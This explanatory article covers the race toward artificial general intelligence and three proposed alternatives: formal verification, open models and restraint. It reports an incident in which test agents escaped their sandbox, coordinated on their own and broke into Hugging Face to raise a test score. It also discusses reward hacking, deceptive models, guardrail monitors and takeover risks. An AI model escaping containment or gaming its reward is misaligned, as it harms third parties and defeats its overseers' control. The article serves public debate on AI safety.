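# Alternatives to Racing Toward Artificial General Intelligence: Verification, Open Models and Restraint

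## What is the race to artificial general intelligence, and what would count as an alternative?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A handful of companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments treat the outcome as a question of national power. "Race" here means that each participant goes faster, or takes more risk, than it would alone, because it fears that another will get there first. Critics have proposed three broad alternatives. Developers could build systems that can be proved safe, release their models openly so that no single owner gets all the benefits, or exercise restraint by slowing down, accepting limits or stopping.

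Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that can perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every field, perhaps by as much as they exceed frogs or fieldmice. The same paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently, and a less demanding definition would be met sooner.

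### What goes into a model

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly passes data through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The data include text, code, images and exercises that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming tasks with tests. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for this work, and engineers often measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the methods used, and better ones reach the same capability with fewer operations.

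Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. If each step takes ten times the compute of the last, a model two steps ahead takes a hundred times as much. This is why so few companies can compete at the top, and why governments now use access to chips as a tool of foreign policy.

### Who is racing in late 2026

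A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and the status does not last. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 and taken first place from a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

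Other companies lead on other measures. On Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to 22 November with a rating of 1527, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and biology. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore each led a ranking in the same month. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the other large American contenders.

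The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. Tencent and Baidu also release models. How far behind they are depends heavily on the measure. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, against 65 for Fable 5.2. On Arena, the best Chinese model was only 39 rating points below the leader, which under the usual rating formula means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in early October, before the November releases.

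Time is probably the most useful measure of a race, because it shows how long a leader has before a follower reaches the same point. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models lag American ones by about seven months on average. It suggests adding two more months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release. The leading American laboratories also have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

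The lag is months rather than years partly because of diffusion, the flow of capability from leaders to followers. Followers read published research, hire people, download open models and sometimes steal secrets. They also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader.

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. The Commerce Department restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and has recently tightened its rules on renting them out across Asia. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu has delayed releases as a result, while DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. China's aims are less clear. Associated Press' *As the world debates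 the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing while voicing concern about the risks, whereas Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Both can be true, since a country can compete hard for good AI products without trying to build superintelligence.

American anxiety also does not follow the measured gap very closely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Some critics doubt that geopolitics is the main cause of the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money. The cause affects which alternatives could work, because a domestic law could change a commercial race, while a race between states may need an agreement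 between them.

### Why developers say the pace changed

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with people doing less and less of the work. A model writes the code for experiments, runs them and helps prepare training data. Engineers use the results to train a stronger model, which does more of the work in the next round. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could improve chips and the means of making them at scale.

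The pace of progress depends on whether each round of improvement is shorter than the last. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit within two years. Researchers call this prospect an intelligence explosion. If scarce chips or slow experiments keep the rounds from getting shorter, progress may still be quick, but it won't keep accelerating. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite also point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and everyday use before they change an economy.

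In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster "since roughly this summer", mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Some disclosures fit his account. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 4 June, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Both dates come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That autumn, the top score on the Intelligence Index rose from 58 to 65 in under a month.

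None of these figures measures recursive self-improvement directly. The share of code written by AI is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how far AI decides which experiments to run. The autumn jump in the index is between two different products, and the newer one costs users twice as much, so some of the gain may come from a bigger model. There is decent evidence that AI now does a large part of the labour of AI development, but weaker evidence that this makes each generation arrive sooner.

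### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, moved the debate more than any benchmark did. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that its engineers had tried to seal off from the internet, and the agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got out. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, says they turned an internal software tool into a message board and coordinated there without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages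 in Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company; they did it to try to score higher on the test.

OpenAI noticed the incident on 19 July and disclosed it publicly two days later. It stressed that the test conditions did not resemble its normal products and that no customer data had leaked. The economic damage was small. Amodei worried that a more capable future swarm that disregarded its instructions in the same way might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. His forecast extrapolates from a single case, though he adds that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his own company.

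People drew different lessons after OpenAI said its models had escaped a testing environment. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that no company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Amodei asked for a slower pace, as did more than 1,200 employees of AI companies in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

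### Three alternatives

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to AGI: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. They add that the hurry encourages everyone to skimp on safety. Each alternative addresses a different part of these problems.

Changing how AI systems are designed is meant to prevent a loss of control. Supporters of this approach want developers to build systems that come with a proof of safe behaviour, or to build Tool AI, which stays under human direction because it lacks full autonomy, full generality or both. Companies and countries could still compete, but to build better tools rather than a machine that nobody can direct. In the July break-in, a proof about the software that isolated OpenAI's agents might have ruled out some of the flaws they exploited, but it would not have covered the credentials exposed at another company.

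Openness changes who holds the technology without changing its design. Much of the pressure to race comes from the prospect that the first to reach AGI might dominate markets or other states. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, arriving first is worth less, and businesses everywhere can build on the technology without paying one owner. Delangue also argues that open models have a safety benefit, because outsiders can study them and use them to defend themselves. But attackers can download them too, and a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

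Advocates of restraint think the problem is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, and that competition makes each developer skip work it would otherwise do. Amodei thinks the value of any slowdown depends on what people would do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

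Verification, open models and restraint can depend on or conflict with one another. Proofs take time, and supporters of a safer design may need restraint to get that time. Openness can work against restraint, because a government can order a company to stop training but has far less control over people who already have copies of the company's model.

### What "verification" and "open" mean

"Verification" has two senses in this debate, and confusing them makes some proposals look stronger than they are. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. A programmer might prove that a railway signalling program never gives two crossing trains a green light, provided that the hardware works and the track plan is correct. Compliance checking means finding out whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. Amodei uses "verifiability"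 in this second sense. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with employee-like access, and confirm that the companies do what they have promised. A government with a formal proof about one model might still not know whether a rival was secretly training another, and inspectors could confirm that every data centre was idle even if nobody had learned how to make AI safe.

"Open" is an even looser term. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. "Open source" in the strict sense also requires the training code and information about the data, so that others can study how the model was made. Delangue uses "open" more broadly, to mean a habit of working in public and sharing tools. Even the "open-weight" label can be applied before a model's weights are available. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight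 model while noting that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. "Open" and "Chinese" are not interchangeable either, since the Chinese company Alibaba sells its Qwen 4 model only as an online service, while the American company Thinking Machines Lab has released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini.

### From pacing to pause to ban

Proposals for restraint differ in degree. Pacing slows the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A rule that only delays the public release of finished models does not count as pacing, ChinaTalk points out, because the models inside the company keep improving at the same rate. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can be used to help build a more capable one does count. Amodei compares it to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, in an essay summarised in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI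 ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier development. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. On 30 November its chief executive described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the company wants the mechanism to exist but doesn't want it used yet. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. This halts one project at one company, and Amodei presents it as part of pacing.

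A ban has no set end, or ends only when stated conditions are met. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Such a ban lasts longer than a pause but may stop less in the meantime, because it forbids only one class of system. A rule meant to set the pace of development can also work as a ban. Amodei would bar companies from training or deploying more capable models until they meet matching safety standards. This would set a pace if companies could meet the standards in a few months, but it would work as a ban for as long as nobody knew how to meet them.

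## Why do the leading developers and governments say they must keep going?

In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a stop to AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology offers great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that people could build it safely. Other supporters of continued development give other reasons, and some, including the American president, think the danger is much smaller than Amodei does.

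### A rival would build it anyway

If AGI will be built no matter what any one country does, a country that stops only gives up its say over who controls it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT and opposes this position, has often heard this argument and summarizes it as a template: superintelligence is inevitable because of X, so it had better come from our side.

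The stakes are largely military. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to make its rule permanent.

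He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would make their safety rules compatible, defend each other with AI-run cyberdefences and drones, and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Any country willing to meet the standards could join, and he hopes every country eventually will. Export controls would slow rivals down and also make membership attractive, because countries outside the coalition couldn't buy the best chips.

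An earlier version of the plan, which he called an "entente", also had the democracies "scaling quickly". By the autumn of 2026 he was asking for both a slower pace and strict export controls. This combination preserves the lead only if the controls slow rivals at least as much as the slower pace slows the leaders.

President Trump also refuses to stop, but his argument is simpler. In September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to warnings about global warming, which he calls a hoax, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also ruled out working with China on the technology, arguing that the leading country has no reason to open up its work. Earlier that month he had blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", as *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)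 reports. If the danger is that small, racing carries little risk. Amodei thinks the danger is real and wants binding regulation, so he needs a stronger reason to continue.

On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government would oppose anything that might "control and stifle" AI. Reports differ on what else he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that it was "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that it was "robust" regulation. Only the first would leave room for strict American laws. His government does regulate AI when the rules slow a rival. Only days before the speech, it had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centres. Trump also told NBC that he and President Xi had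 agreed that guardrails were good, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

### A lead buys time for caution

Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety. Suppose a rival will reach AGI in five years whatever anyone else does. A leader that hurries and gets close in four can use the fifth year to test a system that is nearly AGI. A slower leader has the same five years, but does its safety work on weaker models, from which it may learn less. The argument fails if the rival reaches AGI sooner because it speeds up in response or copies what the leader has built. It also fails if the leader never uses its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the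 Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment.

Some supporters of speed also argue that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, partly because powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take this argument seriously but think it overlooks that developers must also be able to stop. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, and tests show whether the developer's systems are about to pass it. But a warning is of little use to a developer under too much pressure to act on it, and a race creates that pressure. Faster development also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before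 the next one replaces it.

Another argument for speed is that it would shorten the time in which governments don't know how close their rivals are to AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. Getting through that period quickly could therefore make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already making developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on AGI ending the uncertainty, but states could just as well begin disputing who has the better system once it arrives.

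### A careful leader raises everyone's standards

Amodei also argues for what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, benefits from it, and so gives its competitors a reason to copy it. He stresses that this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

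A company trying to beat unsafe developers to AGI has to stay ahead of them, while one trying to set an example could do so from second place. But Amodei concedes that the example works better when the leading company sets it, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So his strategy gives Anthropic a reason to advance the technology that it wants everyone to handle more slowly. He admits to many mistakes in managing this tension, though he thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

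That record is hard to judge because nobody can observe how careful the industry would have been without Anthropic. The company committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and a White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. This fits his account, but after the Hugging Face break-in the other companies had their own reasons to accept evaluators. A state laboratory that doesn't compete for the same recruits or customers would face little pressure to follow Anthropic's example. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, and a good example is least likely to influence that developer.

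### Delay costs lives and growth

One argument for continuing is that if AI can cure diseases, people will die while they wait for it. Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up the search for treatments. He expects it to produce drugs for diseases that have no successful treatment, and drugs whose stronger effects can be tested in smaller trials. Trump makes the economic version of the argument, and in Shenzhen he credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*.

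The harm from a delay depends on how fast everyone else can use what AI produces. Amodei himself notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and that a flood of new candidates could overwhelm the approval system. If regulators are the bottleneck, reaching AGI a year later would lead to fewer deaths than a simple count suggests. The argument also depends on the AI doing what people want. Tegmark thinks controllable tools could provide almost everything people now hope for from AI, and that the rest would be worth a wait of a couple of decades.

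### How hard is control?

Tegmark's main objection is that winning is worthless if nobody can control what the winner has built. He calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which would leave the winner better off than the loser. In his view, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, so it would make no difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship got there first.

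Tegmark's objection rests on his belief that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that most of their safety training teaches a language model not to say harmful things, which is different from giving it harmless goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other programs, which researchers know even less about how to control. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship far more than loss of control might still prefer to risk building AGI. Tegmark replies that even this person should want both countries to build only powerful tools they can control, since nuclear deterrence would discourage either from trying to conquer the other.

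Amodei disagrees about the odds. He thinks careful training, better ways of looking inside models and a willingness to hold them back can make the risk very small. No experiment can settle the question yet, because the systems in dispute don't exist. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Their answers were guesses, and a power-seeking AI wouldn't necessarily be unstoppable. Still, if so many researchers expect the problem to arise, a plan for AGI needs to rest on more than the belief that someone will solve it in time.

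Controllable AGI would also leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Only one is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The winner of the race could also misuse an obedient AGI, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop it from being completed. A series of rapid disruptions could add up to a social collapse. People could also gradually hand over power to AI, because organisations that rely on it more outcompete those that rely on it less. Most of these problems need laws, treaties and new institutions rather than better engineering. Those take years to build, and a race shortens the time available.

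### How decisive would a lead be?

Racing makes sense only if the winner gets something worth the risk. Supporters of racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would provide it. If we numbered levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would be hard, because the follower can steal the leader's models. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means a company can withstand the best-funded attacks by states. An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before anyone could steal anything, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and then no country would hold the advantage.

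If a lead would be decisive, a rival has a reason to use force before it is too late. This is one way a race could lead to the war Rendall and colleagues warn of. Governments can count missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure one another's AI, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A state that thought AI could find its submarines and mobile missiles might also fire early in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and some analysts expect countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against very advanced AI.

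The more decisive supporters of racing think the advantage from winning would be, the more reason a rival has to attack before they get it. If the advantage wouldn't be decisive, they have less reason to take risks for it. Even if the United States won peacefully, its monopoly on superintelligence might allow someone to become a dictator there.

### How would a rival behave?

Those who argue for racing assume that China is trying to reach AGI first, or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The November rules on foreign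 data centres are evidence against this view.

By racing toward AGI, the United States could provoke the Chinese race it means to respond to. Supporters of racing describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that, given the dangers, racing benefits a country only if its rival is also racing, and perhaps not even then. If so, a country that races would give its rival the strongest reason to race too.

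They also consider influencing a rival through deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. They think this could gain time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without large, visible data centres, and a mistaken strike on a data centre could start a war. They prefer enforceable international agreements. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can help even without an agreement by sharing its safety methods, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

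Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. A supporter of the coalition strategy would expect an authoritarian rival to catch up while the other country held back. China's public caution doesn't settle this disagreement, since a government planning to catch up during an American slowdown would also have good reason to sound cautious.

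## What could be built instead of AGI?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can have most of the benefits of AI without building AGI, though most advocates of racing treat those benefits and the dangers of AGI as inseparable. He wants laws that discourage companies from combining the properties that make a system hard to control. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make today's AI possible, wants to train a highly intelligent system that has no goals of its own.

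### Three properties that are dangerous together

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests that AGI should stand for autonomous general intelligence. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision. It is general if it can handle many kinds of work, including work its developers never trained it for, and intelligent if it performs as well as a human expert. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers arise when one system is strong in all three, because it could replace people rather than help them, and nobody could reliably predict what it would do. He compares such a system to a pet tiger, and a tool with only one or two of the properties to a chainsaw, which can still hurt someone but is less dangerous.

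His tests sort some familiar systems as follows:

| System | Autonomous? | General? | Intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Yes, if it drives as well as an expert |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | No | Yes |
| Coding agent of late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Aguirre rates the car as autonomous and AlphaFold as intelligent, but neither as general. The last row applies his tests to newer products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for days without human direction, so they easily count as autonomous. Coding agents run on general language models, and Aguirre counts even GPT-4, from 2023, as general. He also counts OpenAI's o3 as expert-level, and today's models are stronger.

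Yet his glossary, written in March 2025, lists "advanced coding assistants" as examples of Tool AI. That was reasonable when a programmer had to check most of what an assistant wrote. Less than two years later, the same kind of product meets all three of his criteria for danger. A system that can write and run any program can do most of what people do with computers, which weakens the argument a company could make that its agent is narrow because customers only use it for programming.

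### Compute caps and liability

Aguirre would allow powerful tools if people made the important decisions and developers could guarantee limits on anything the tools did by themselves. A guarantee, for him, is a number, such as the expected failure rate, with a good reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs will eventually provide that reason.

Two hard caps would support this. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap also counts the operations used to prepare the data and to train any larger model whose outputs the new model was trained on, so a company couldn't get around it by distillation. No model had used that much training compute when Aguirre wrote. He would start with an American halt to larger training runs and extend it by treaty.

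The speed cap would constrain some uses more than others. By his estimate, a language model needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. Models that reason at length need far more, and o3 would have needed roughly 10²⁰ to solve a set of visual puzzles as quickly as a competent person. The speed cap would therefore permit o3's kind of reasoning at about human speed, but not much faster. Neither cap would much affect narrow scientific models. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so a model could use five million times as much as AlphaFold did and stay within the training cap.

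The caps would get weaker with time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same holds for frontier models, regulators would have to lower the cap tenfold every two and a half years to keep capability where it was. He concedes that a compute limit might then not be useful for long.

Aguirre's other main tool is liability. In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a company was at fault. For systems strong in all three properties, he wants strict liability, which means the developer pays even if it was careful. American law already treats explosives this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be liable for the harm, and the companies would have to divide the payment among themselves. Executives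 and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A developer could return to the ordinary rules by convincing an agency or an accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or by using at most a tenth of each cap. Regulation would follow the same pattern. A company would have to register a system strong in two of the properties before training it, and pass independent safety audits before releasing it. If the system were strong in all three, a regulator would have to approve the safety plan before training began. Anything above the caps would be illegal.

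Under these rules, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face for the July break-in even if nobody proved carelessness. But the damage was small, so OpenAI would owe little, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large disasters, but he wants it because legislators could pass it quickly, while they build a proper regulator.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, has tried to picture a world that chose such tools. In a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, advanced systems with limited agency provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Petrini and Erkers consulted researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and also wrote a companion scenario about decentralised development that favours defensive technologies. Both scenarios run to 2035, and the institute's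 *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions. They can help people see what Tool AI would require, but they are not evidence that it would work. Aguirre was among those consulted, so the Tool AI scenario isn't independent support for his essay.

### A scientist without goals

Bengio calls his proposal "Scientist AI". In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. LawZero divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It wants to limit the first two and make the AI as intelligent as possible. Unlike AlphaFold, a Scientist AI could answer questions on any subject.

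Language models learn by imitating human text, and then by earning rewards for answers that people like. Bengio worries that they pick up human drives from the text and learn to flatter or deceive from the rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different training method, which would produce a "Scientist AI". If a company writes that its bridge is safe, an ordinary model learns to produce sentences like that one. A Scientist AI would record as fact only that the company made the claim, and would separately use all its other data to estimate the probability that the bridge is safe.

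The predictor would also get no reward based on what happens after it answers. If it predicted a bank run and the prediction caused one, the developers could not reward it for being right, because it might then learn to make its predictions come true. They could only add the event to the training data for a later model. Separate software would use the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the answer's release, and would withhold the answer if releasing it raised that probability too much.

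The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors that score similarly on the training objective. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be no more than one in a million. The argument depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and his co-authors think R is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together. They think C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. These are plausible arguments rather than measurements, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them. The paper also specifies what the step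 that separates facts from claims must achieve, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 employees in July 2026 and hadn't settled on a product. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio as saying that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Somebody would therefore have to pay for a Scientist AI on the scale of a frontier model, and TRT World puts LawZero's funding at $30 million.

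After the Hugging Face incident, Bengio began to expect trouble sooner. He told CBS News that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). LawZero now wants to show that a different kind of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get its reward and tries to hide it.

### Do tools stay tools?

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools tend to become agents. One reason is money, because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. Suppose a programming job takes an agent 200 steps of 30 seconds each. Working alone, the agent finishes in an hour and 40 minutes, but if a programmer spends two minutes checking each step, the job takes more than eight hours. Gwern also thought agents would become more capable than tools, since a system that chooses its own data and experiments can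 learn more than one that waits for people to choose them.

The industry has largely behaved as Aguirre expected. He admits that the assistants of early 2025 stayed tool-like mainly because they weren't good enough to be trusted with more. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. Developers then tried to make models more reliable by rewarding whole sequences of actions that solved a problem. TIME reports that the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. By June 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

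Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories still pursue agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). All this evidence shows more about what developers want to sell than about how far ordinary customers have switched.

LawZero is moving towards agents too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such extensions as its current research, though the July safety argument doesn't cover them. This is consistent with *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where Bengio presents AI without agency as a possible first step towards safe agents. Any ability to act would come from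 separate code that people can inspect. This makes Scientist AI a slower and perhaps safer route to agents rather than a permanent alternative. Wiblin adds that critics expect it to arrive too late to matter.

Supporters of Tool AI reply that much of AI's value doesn't depend on autonomy. Their best example is AlphaFold, which is cheap, narrow and used by biologists around the world. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Newer examples from science fit the argument less well because they involve general models. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) recounts how, in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposed a formula in particle physics and another of the company's models proved it. But physicists from several universities worked with the models, so the result doesn't show that research needs a machine acting alone.

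Other researchers have also built systems that work without human direction. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to Bengio's, that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, which is a modest standard. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that some groups now connect such systems to automated laboratories, where the systems choose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next. ARIA sees only "early shoots" so far. AlphaFold shows that a narrow tool can transform one field, but it required a well-defined problem and a large collection of known protein structures. Many scientific problems are poorly defined and lack comparable data.

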